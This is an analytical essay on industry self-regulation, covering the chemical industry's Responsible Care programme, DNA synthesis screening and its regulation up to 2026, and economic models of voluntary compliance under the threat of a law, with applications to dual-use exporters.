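King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories above a certain size must report their emissions. They studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

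The study weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and classed a facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. To measure how well known each company was, the study asked business students whether they recognised the company's name or brands.

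Large companies, well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, as Olson's reasoning would suggest. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch, and companies in dirtier branches, were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox took the last two results as a sign of adverse selection.

That reading is open to doubt. The association adopted Responsible Care for all its existing members, so most of the members in 1990 had not joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined later are a better test, and King and Lenox found little difference between them and the existing members. They also conceded that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were.

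They first compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for size, visibility, existing pollution and similar factors, and found that members improved more slowly. Because members might differ from non-members in some lasting way that the data did not capture, they then used a fixed-effects model, which removes such differences by comparing each company or facility with its own record over time. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

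The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. A fixed-effects model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Both models also explained very little of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a factory installs new equipment. The safest conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped.

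The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care helped reduce emissions, but mostly at companies that never joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. Their main concern was that companies choose whether to join. If those that joined found pollution hardest to cut, members would perform poorly even if the programme helped them.

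Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for factors that would push a company towards joining without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones owned by non-members comes closer to an experiment. For companies with a single plant, the researchers used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

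They found that members' plants had toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 per cent higher than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equals more than three years of progress. Members' emissions were higher than they would otherwise have been, but did not necessarily rise.

The method depends on the New Jersey clean-up having no effect in Louisiana. Dow's engineers might well apply what they learned at one plant to the other, but that would make members look cleaner, so it cannot easily explain the result. A more serious worry is that long-standing members of the association may have had older plants or differed in other ways that affect pollution. The size of the estimate also varied. In the working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and concentrated on pollution per employee, most versions of the calculation showed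 no average difference, and several showed members' air pollution 7 to 9 per cent higher. None showed that the programme had made the average member cleaner.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also question some of King and Lenox's data. King and Lenox estimated a plant's size in earlier years from the ratio it reported between its output and the previous year's. Plants reported this ratio inconsistently, so one whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors can hide a real effect, which is another reason not to read much into the fixed-effects result.

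### Members' accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a quite different result for safety. They studied accidents at 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

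Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* is the best evidence that a scheme without formal penalties can change what companies do, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The accompanying slides show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The large estimate of the effect rests on a calculation that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate among non-members. Matching members with non-members that looked similar gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

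Finger and Gamper-Rabindran credit the programme with making senior managers pay attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual report, and at quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed lagging companies to follow the codes. Defenders of voluntary schemes have these mechanisms in mind when they argue that shame and example can change how companies behave.

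Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same meetings improved safety but did not reduce pollution because safety pays. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, workers have their own reasons to follow safety rules, and much of the improvement comes from better management, which is fairly cheap. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and since the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, a company might get nothing back for the expense. If this is right, peer pressure can persuade companies to do things already close to being in their interest, but has much less effect where restraint costs them money.

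### Bringing in outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care had long said that companies should not assess their own performance. In 1996 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, introduced reviews by industry peers, but these did not check whether a company was breaking the law. It then adopted third-party certification, in which an independent auditor checks that a company follows the rules it has accepted. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

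The change allowed researchers to compare members with non-members before and after 2005. If certification worked, members should have improved more than non-members after audits began. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between the two groups and for anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession. It can still mislead if something else affected only members at about the same time.

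In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. A 2013 draft had reported that members' emissions fell after certification, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the details of the analysis.

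Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and again found no significant effect. This result is hard to interpret because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a larger sample but still included only 150 accidents, 23 of them at members' plants after certification began. With the usual margin of error, its main estimate is consistent with certification having halved members' accident rate or raised it by three-quarters. Li and colleagues also had to guess who had been a member from 2002 to 2004, because the association refused to tell them.

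They also found in the 2014 version that membership was no longer associated with fewer accidents between 1995 and 2010. Perhaps the early benefit had faded, or other companies had caught up. Accidents also became less likely at plants that government inspectors had visited or fined in earlier years. However, inspectors often come because of an accident, and a plant that has just had one may be unlikely to have another soon anyway.

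Other results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which factories that obtained outside certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, went on to pollute less. Andrew King still thought independent checks useful in his retrospective, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He observed that the more successful schemes often have them, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The usual example is the nuclear operators' institute, which had a government regulator behind it.

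The American Chemistry Council presents its own record more favourably. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004 and reports that members' most serious process safety events have fallen by 24 per cent since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members. In the 1990s emissions fell across the whole industry, and no faster among members, so figures for members alone are weak evidence of the programme's effect.

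One reason the auditors made so little measurable difference may be that they certified a company's management system, meaning its plans, procedures and reviews. A factory can have an excellent system and still emit a lot of toxic waste.

### From chemical plants to dual-use sales

These studies all measured pollution and accidents, not weapons-related sales, and no public database would let anyone repeat them on dual-use exporters. Anyone applying their results to trade has to argue that the incentives are alike.

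For an exporter, turning away a profitable buyer resembles cutting pollution, because the company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to others. Other parts of a compliance programme are more like accident prevention. Teaching sales staff to recognise a suspicious enquiry costs little and may save the company from prosecution. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right about why safety improved, a voluntary scheme for exporters should do fairly well at spreading training and good procedures, but badly at getting members to give up large orders that are doubtful but legal.

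Members of a voluntary scheme would find it easier to shirk in dual-use trade than in the chemical industry. Chemical companies knew that anyone could look up their reported emissions, and King and Lenox still found no sign that membership helped. They added that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Enquiries to a pump maker leave no public record. An auditor could confirm that the company has a form for checking customers, but would find it much harder to judge whether the salesman believed the answers.

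The legal background also differs. Some of the chemicals in the pollution studies had no legal limits, while an exporter that knowingly supplies a weapons programme commits a crime in many countries. Fear of prosecution may make members of an export scheme take its rules more seriously than chemical companies took theirs, though it would then be hard to tell how much of their restraint was voluntary.

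High average compliance is also less useful in export control than in pollution control. If nine out of ten factories cut their emissions, the air is cleaner whatever the tenth does, but if nine out of ten pump makers refuse a sale, they achieve little if the tenth sells. A scheme for exporters would therefore have to include nearly every company able to make the item, even small ones that would bear only 2 per cent of the loss and have no reason to join. That is hopeless for ordinary industrial goods with thousands of makers. It is more realistic for specialised equipment made by only a few companies, where each would bear a large share of any loss and the buyer, like Soreq, has few alternatives.

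## Competition on price and speed: gene synthesis screening

The market for made-to-order DNA is more concentrated than most dual-use trades. A laboratory sends a company the sequence it wants as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. According to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), about four companies control a significant portion of the bulk trade, while dozens of smaller ones specialise in long or difficult sequences. Researchers use this DNA to develop medicines and crops, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many sellers check orders and customers before they make anything.

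Besides free riding, gene synthesis companies face the problem that a biologist who dislikes one company's questions can usually order the same gene from another. Soreq, by contrast, could not get Leybold's heating elements elsewhere. Gene synthesis companies compete mainly on quality, price and turnaround time, and screening raises prices and slows delivery. Even a company that cares a good deal about preventing misuse may struggle to pay for checks that its rivals skip.

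### What a company checks

Gene synthesis screening covers both the DNA and the person ordering it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the procedure that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main association, adopted in 2009. Software compares each order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with a large public collection of known sequences. If it finds a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, accepts it after more checks on the customer, or rejects it.

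Customers must name their institution and give contact details, and the company checks their names against official lists. Anyone who orders DNA from a tightly controlled pathogen must also explain what it is for, and the company independently confirms that the customer is genuine. It keeps the records for eight years.

A DNA company has one advantage over a pump maker, because its orders are text and software can check every one in full. But it can't determine why a customer wants a gene, so the company still has to assess the customer's purpose, much as Leybold does.

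### What the checks cost

Screening software costs less than the experts who review its results. Hovde and colleagues list several free programs, and some firms sell a service that screens both orders and customers. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so false alarms are common, and a highly paid scientist has to review each one. In a report carried by KBIA, a Missouri public radio station, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall called screening costs "kind of fixed" while the cost of making genes keeps falling. Reviewing a flagged gene takes just as long whether it sells for $100 or $1,000, so review takes up a growing share of the price as prices fall.

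In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs the American DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening also delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest burden was not knowing what screening counts as good enough. Companies could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists did not know which supplier would flag an order, or what paperwork would then satisfy that supplier.

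Gammack calls screening "operationally costly", while Hovde and colleagues call the cost modest, and neither gives a cost per order. Both were arguing for compulsory screening, but he wanted to show that responsible companies carry an unfair burden, and they wanted to show that every company could afford to screen. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different parts of the market. Hovde and colleagues say that for companies that make difficult sequences, screening is a small part of operating costs. In the bulk trade, where companies sell much the same product, even a small saving can win an order.

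### When screening stops paying

The figures in this example are invented. A gene synthesis company spends $85 to make and deliver each order and needs a profit of $10. Screening software adds $1 per order. The software flags 2 per cent of orders for expert review, which costs $200 per flagged order and adds an average of $4 to the cost of every order. The company therefore charges $100, of which $5 pays for screening. A rival that does not screen, but has the same profit and other costs, charges $95.

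The company can keep screening and lose some customers, or it can stop, match the rival's price and keep them all. It earns $10 an order either way. Suppose that screening is worth $200,000 a year to the company, because it lowers the risk of a scandal or a lawsuit. Screening then stops paying when:

*orders lost × profit per order > the value of screening to the company*

At $10 an order, the limit is 20,000 orders, or 20 per cent of the company's business.

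Suppose the cost of making each order falls from $85 to $35, so that the company charges $50 and its rival $45. Screening still costs $5, but its share of the company's price has risen from 5 to 10 per cent. A laboratory with a fixed budget used to get about 5 per cent more DNA from the rival, and now gets about 11 per cent more. The company can still afford to lose 20,000 orders, but it is more likely to lose them.

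Better software that flagged only 0.5 per cent of orders would cut the cost of screening from $5 to $2 an order. If the company had fixed costs, such as a compliance office, losing customers would hurt it more than the example suggests, because it would have to spread those costs over fewer orders. Delays can drive customers away just as higher prices do, since a laboratory that needs a gene quickly may order from whichever company asks the fewest questions.

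### The cheaper standard of 2009

Companies started screening orders before the industry had agreed on a method. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2006 it and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for sensible regulation. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

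Five German companies formed a separate group in 2007, the International Association Synthetic Biology, and began to draft a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare every order with a public database, and human experts would identify the closest match. Many companies already worked roughly this way. According to Epstein and colleagues, the experts' time was expensive, and the falling price of DNA left little margin to pay for it.

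In July 2009 the group announced that it would publish its code that November. Shortly afterwards, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed an alternative, leading to what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war". Under their proposal, software would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences, which the two companies would keep up to date, and no human would analyse the results. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough.

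Price alone did not decide which standard won. Critics objected that the cheaper standard was weaker than what many companies were already doing, and its supporters withdrew it by September. The German group finished its code on 3 November. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the IGSC, whose protocol also required expert review.

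The result shows that large companies could not easily defend a visibly weaker standard, even when customers wanted cheap DNA. It is less reassuring about competition in general, because the companies had reason to expect that officials would soon judge whatever they adopted. The US government had been working on guidance for two years and published a draft eight days after the IGSC's announcement. Anyone could also compare the two proposals on paper. Outsiders cannot see how carefully a reviewer checks a flagged order when the customer is in a hurry, so cost pressure can more easily weaken that review.

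### Two decades of voluntary screening

The final guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), had no legal force. It recommended that companies check customers for warning signs, screen every order for double-stranded DNA, and contact the FBI if they could not settle their doubts. The department took costs into account, and rejected a more demanding way of comparing sequences partly because experts would have had to spend much more time on the results. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted.

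In 2015 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was pervasive. Two years later the IGSC tightened its protocol, with members promising to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. The written standard therefore became stricter as DNA got cheaper, whereas a simple theory of price competition would predict the opposite.

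It is harder to tell how well companies follow the standard. A test purchase by the *Guardian* in 2006 showed that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all. The IGSC did not yet exist, so the test cannot show whether its members do better than other companies.

The IGSC represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Hovde and colleagues, but they also report an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Competition could explain this difference, because small companies have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of a compliance office, but reputation could explain it too. Both probably matter, and no published count of customers lost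 to cheaper rivals shows how much each contributes.

A careless seller does less harm if dangerous buyers cannot find it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. The goals are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for enough uncertainty about the rest that a bad actor cannot easily pick them out. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the last seller, but it is hard to combine with pressure from buyers, because a public list of companies that screen would help dishonest customers identify those that don't, as well as helping honest laboratories choose a supplier.

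### Buyers who insist on screening

Customers can reverse the incentive by refusing to buy from companies that skip the checks. In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments, including one to buy DNA only from companies that screen to industry standards. Signing is easy, because many signatories probably use well-known suppliers anyway and nobody inspects their invoices. The pledge also has no effect on customers who would never sign it.

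A university's purchasing office can do more, because it can block an order. Mehta and Hopkins list a 2022 California law on gene synthesis and the state's public universities, and the University of California's 2023 purchasing guidance.

The American government has far more buying power, through the research it funds. A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that grants depend on using compliant suppliers, and the Venter Institute's report made a similar case in 2015. In the invented example, suppose that laboratories bound by such a rule place half of the company's 100,000 orders. If the company stops screening, it loses the $500,000 a year in profit from those orders, as well as the $200,000 that screening was already worth. It should therefore keep screening even if every other customer leaves for the rival. But a rival that sells only to private customers would still have no reason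 to start screening.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A rule tied to federal funding could leave out a larger share of DNA orders, because drug companies and contract laboratories are among the main buyers.

### From a condition on grants towards a law

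The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) adopted this approach in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the framework. The first stage, planned for April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The second, planned for October 2026, lowered the threshold to 50 and added sequences known to contribute to disease, even if they did not come from a listed organism.

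President Trump withdrew the order behind the framework in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order sought stronger enforcement and a way to extend screening to research without federal funding. Officials missed the deadline by 15 months.

Companies spent those months without a settled rule. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the 2025 order had countermanded the funding requirement, while Hovde and colleagues wrote as though grant holders still had to comply. In October 2026, Ram still expected the stricter stage to start on the 13th, although the government had not issued the guidance it had promised (*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2026). A company that had paid to prepare for each date would have gained little advantage over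 a rival that had waited.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that has long campaigned for DNA screening, describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report orders that raise concern, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

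NIST will also test suppliers, whereas the earlier framework relied on their own statements. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It still does not cover private buyers, a later president can change it, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

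### What the Senate bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover the whole American market. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It applies to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to makers and resellers of the machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules under which:

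- Companies screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences, and verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose.
- Companies can share information about suspicious orders, with protection for customers' privacy, so that someone can spot a pattern spread across several sellers.
- Auditors check the work, and testers try to get past it at random intervals.
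- A company that fails has a grace period to put things right before it loses its certified status.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. The larger sum would trouble a small DNA maker but not one of the four big ones. Losing certification might hurt a big company more than that penalty, because the bill would bar anyone who receives federal funds from buying from a company that does not comply.

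The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American company could still serve foreign customers without the new checks, though export controls on certain pathogens and their genes would still apply. NTI wants the final law to cover foreign customers too. By mid-November 2026, neither S. 3741 nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. Both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI was already asking for a combined version in the next Congress.

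The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Mehta and Hopkins report that the mandate would cover all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the European Union, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. A company with revenue of $300 million could be fined up to $15 million, 20 times the maximum in the Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expected the mandate to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. A New Zealand bill that would have made screening compulsory has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

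### Why companies that screen want a mandate

Gammack argues that one company's failure can undermine the work of all the others, and that a company that skips screening may win the order. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories. The AI companies were asking for a duty on another industry, so the DNA makers' signatures are better evidence about the cost of screening.

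In the invented example, a mandate would force the rival to screen and raise its price to $100. The first company could then keep screening without losing customers. It would want the law even if it planned to stop screening without one, so support for a mandate is weak evidence of conscience. Support is better evidence that competition matters, because a company that lost no orders to rivals that don't screen would gain much less from a law requiring them to.

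With an agreed standard, the companies would also know how much screening is enough. At present, managers cannot show that they need to spend more on reviewers, and they cannot be sure of avoiding blame if they spend less.

Most of the benefit of screening goes to the public. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis which estimated that compulsory screening yields £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop one, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Even if it is right, a company has to recover the cost of screening through the price of the genes it sells.

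### Small companies, foreign sellers and laboratory machines

A small company may have to hire its first compliance officer to meet a rule that a large competitor already follows. Hovde and colleagues reply that free software and paid screening services keep the cost down. They add that many small firms already know their customers from working closely with them on each design, and could document this. That is plausible for a start-up with 30 regular customers, but it would not help a small company that sells cheap DNA through a website, which is also the kind most likely to save money by not checking.

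To limit the burden of screening, the Senate bill allows faster checks for established institutions, exempts clearly harmless products from customer screening, and offers official help with ambiguous results. That help could save small companies some of their scarce expert time.

Another worry is that American companies would pay for checks while overseas rivals undercut them. Under the Senate bill, those rivals would have to follow the same rules to sell in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases of synthetic DNA, and think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Large Chinese companies such as BGI have already joined the IGSC, but Hovde and colleagues found that only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the American framework. Researchers also told them that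 laboratories were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China.

Foreign companies with many American customers have a reason to comply with an American mandate, since they want to keep access to that market, but companies that sell only elsewhere do not. An American court may also have trouble collecting damages from a seller with no assets in the country. The mandate would therefore protect domestic companies in their home market, but if Congress extended it to their foreign customers, as NTI proposes, it would put them at a disadvantage abroad against competitors that don't comply. The European law would reduce that disadvantage.

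Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, could undercut screening. If rules covered only mail-order DNA, a laboratory could avoid delays by buying a machine. The November 2026 policy therefore requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work.

Older machines remain in use. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, quotes Gronvall's concern that the policy applies only to newly made machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues wrote the day after the policy's release that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on making benchtop machines secure. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to take working machines away from satisfied customers,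 so the older machines will probably stay in use until they wear out.

### Whether large companies would capture the rules

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that their smaller competitors cannot meet. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Mehta and Hopkins take the risk seriously because large companies can comply more easily. Hovde and colleagues think capture is unlikely, arguing that the large companies' efficient factories already keep newcomers out of the bulk market far more effectively than screening costs would, and that the specialists compete on what they can make.

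The argument for a screening mandate is strongest if screening is cheap. But the cheaper it is, the less a careless company gains by skipping it, and the weaker the case that responsible companies need protection from unfair competition. Supporters of a mandate can resolve this tension only by being specific about the costs. Running free software is cheap for every company, but expert review and customer checks can be expensive for one with thin margins. A law based on testing whether dangerous orders get through would leave a small company free to find a cheaper method, while a law requiring a large compliance department would favour companies that already have one.

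Large companies do not always want strict rules. In 2009, two of the biggest manufacturers proposed the cheaper standard, and some critics complained that it was too weak. A large company may lobby for costly rules that burden its rivals or for lax ones that save it money, so a rule is better judged by its content than by the size of the companies supporting it.

An older objection is that law is too slow for this industry. *Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued for voluntary guidelines and industry best practice because regulations are cumbersome to write and hard to change as technology changes. The concern is reasonable, since Monrad and colleagues say that advances in DNA assembly and AI mean some current screening methods already need changes to be adequate. But the government chose voluntary guidance partly because it would be easy to update, and then took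 13 years to finish revising the 2010 version. The Senate bill would require a review at least every two years. Officials might miss that deadline too, as they missed the one in 2025, but a company that had invested in better screening would at least have a date on which to ask that its competitors do the same.

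## The threat of regulation as a motive

Most industries would rather avoid a new law, though American DNA makers have asked Congress for one. A company that expects a costly mandate may restrain itself in the hope that legislators will not impose it. It can have this motive even if its reputation is sound and its customers do not care about screening. The strength of the motive depends on how likely the law is and how much it would cost the company.

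### What a threat is worth

If voluntary effort would remove the threat entirely, it pays as long as:

*cost of the voluntary effort < probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate*

In this invented example, a new law would cost a pump maker $10 million, and its managers think it has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The expected cost is $4 million, so that is the most they will spend to prevent it. An election then brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and they now put the chance at 10 per cent, which lowers their limit to $1 million. A $3 million programme for checking customers is no longer worth the money to them, although the pumps are as useful to a weapons programme as before.

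Voluntary effort seldom removes the threat of a law entirely. If the programme only cuts the chance of a law from 40 to 25 per cent, it is worth $1.5 million to the company. But some of the spending is still useful if the law passes anyway and requires the same checks.

How much a company will do to avoid a law depends on what the law would cost it, not on how much harm the law would prevent. Companies therefore have little reason to act early to avoid a cheap law, even if that law would save many lives.

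### Pre-empting a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this motive as a three-stage game, using pollution as their example. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the government sets a rule that depends on how much pressure each side applies. Finally, the companies make and sell their goods.

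Lobbying is expensive for the public, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on what to ask for and pay for a campaign. They will therefore settle for less than a law would give them. Suppose a law would be worth $12 million to the public and winning it would cost $5 million. Voluntary measures worth $7 million would leave people just as well off, so companies can keep them from lobbying by offering slightly more.

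If organising costs the public so much that nobody will ever lobby for regulation, companies have no reason to adopt voluntary measures. As that cost falls, companies have to offer stronger measures to prevent lobbying. If it falls far enough, preventing lobbying may cost companies more than fighting the proposed law would, and they may abandon voluntary measures altogether.

Whether self-regulation benefits society depends on what it is compared with. Lobbying already produces less pollution control than an ideal rule would, partly because consumers are numerous and tend to free ride on each other's campaigning. Self-regulation can end up even further from the ideal. But Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, companies and consumers are both better off when self-regulation prevents a law than when companies do nothing and consumers lobby.

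They argue that because voluntary cuts come before any lobbying, consumers who then chose to fight would get cleaner air and spend less on the campaign than if they had fought companies that had made no cuts. If consumers still prefer not to fight, they must be better off than they would have been in the original contest. This holds only if neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. If a voluntary programme made it harder for the public to win later, companies could use it to leave people worse off.

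The model fits exporters less well than polluters. People near a chemical plant can lobby their own legislators, but the likely victims of a weapon built with German pumps may live abroad and have no vote in Germany. They may also not learn of the sale until years later, if at all. In an ordinary year, organising against a careless exporter is probably so difficult that the company can ignore the threat of regulation. A scandal quickly makes organising easier, as it did in Germany when the supplies to Iraq came to light.

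### Bargaining with a regulator

A government can also offer an industry a voluntary agreement. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled such agreements between regulators and polluters when legislation is the likely alternative. The agreements can lower compliance costs by giving companies more flexibility than a law would, and they can reduce the government's administrative costs.

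In the invented example, a law would cost the pump maker $10 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so the company would accept any agreement that cost it less than $4 million. The regulator may accept considerably less protection than the law would provide, because the law might not pass. The terms they reach depend on who bargains better. The public need not lose, because flexible measures costing $4 million might achieve as much as a clumsy law. But if the chance of a law falls to 10 per cent, the company will refuse to pay more than $1 million, however well the regulator bargains.

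Companies can also influence the probability of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats both the threatened rule and its chance of being adopted as outcomes of the political process, including lobbying. A company can therefore spend money on lowering the 40 per cent probability instead of checking customers. It can also make a small voluntary improvement early, so that the regulator has less reason to press for a law and bargains from a weaker position. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) warned that some agreements may raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

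### A threat against a whole industry

Legislators usually threaten to regulate a whole industry, not a single company, so each company would like the others to do the work of preventing the law.

Suppose ten companies face a 40 per cent chance of a law that would cost each of them $10 million. The government will drop the bill if at least eight of them adopt checks, which cost $2 million each. If exactly eight do so, none of them has a reason to stop, because stopping would save $2 million but restore an expected cost of $4 million. The other two avoid the law without paying anything. But if only five companies have adopted checks, a sixth would spend $2 million and achieve nothing. The industry can therefore settle at eight participants or at none.

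Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a similar result. In their model, the government will impose an emissions tax unless the industry meets a target, and some companies have reason to take part even though others free ride. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies acting separately can sometimes prevent a law, but that they cut pollution less than they would if they coordinated. They concluded that antitrust authorities should generally let companies coordinate on pollution control.

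In dual-use trade, a gap remains even when the threat of regulation persuades most firms to police themselves. If a government drops its bill because eight of ten pump makers have joined a voluntary scheme, a determined buyer can still turn to the other two.

### Liability, backlash and powerful buyers

In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer applied this kind of analysis to dual-use suppliers. In their model, drug companies buy materials such as synthetic DNA for research, but someone else might buy them to make a weapon. Stricter checks by the sellers make a disaster less likely but raise the price. The drug companies choose how strict the checks must be.

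A disaster could cost the industry money in two ways. The seller whose product was used might have to pay damages, and a frightened government might regulate so heavily that it shut the technology down. Engelhardt and Maurer call this government reaction "backlash".

If the seller has to pay for all the harm and there is no backlash, the price of DNA includes the expected cost of a disaster. Buyers then choose the level of checking that makes this price as low as possible, which is also the best level for society. If courts would make the seller pay only part of the damage, DNA is too cheap and buyers ask for too little checking.

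Engelhardt and Maurer argue that fear of backlash does not make companies demand enough checks, although executives and some scholars hope it will. If shutting down a technology would cost drug companies $3 billion in profits and patients $7 billion in benefits, the companies will pay for precautions to protect their $3 billion but not the patients' $7 billion. Fear of backlash does lead them to demand stricter checks. But a shutdown would be a further loss to society, so the ideal level of checking rises by more than the level the companies demand. The gap between the two levels shrinks when buyers have more market power, because they then collect a larger share of the technology's value.

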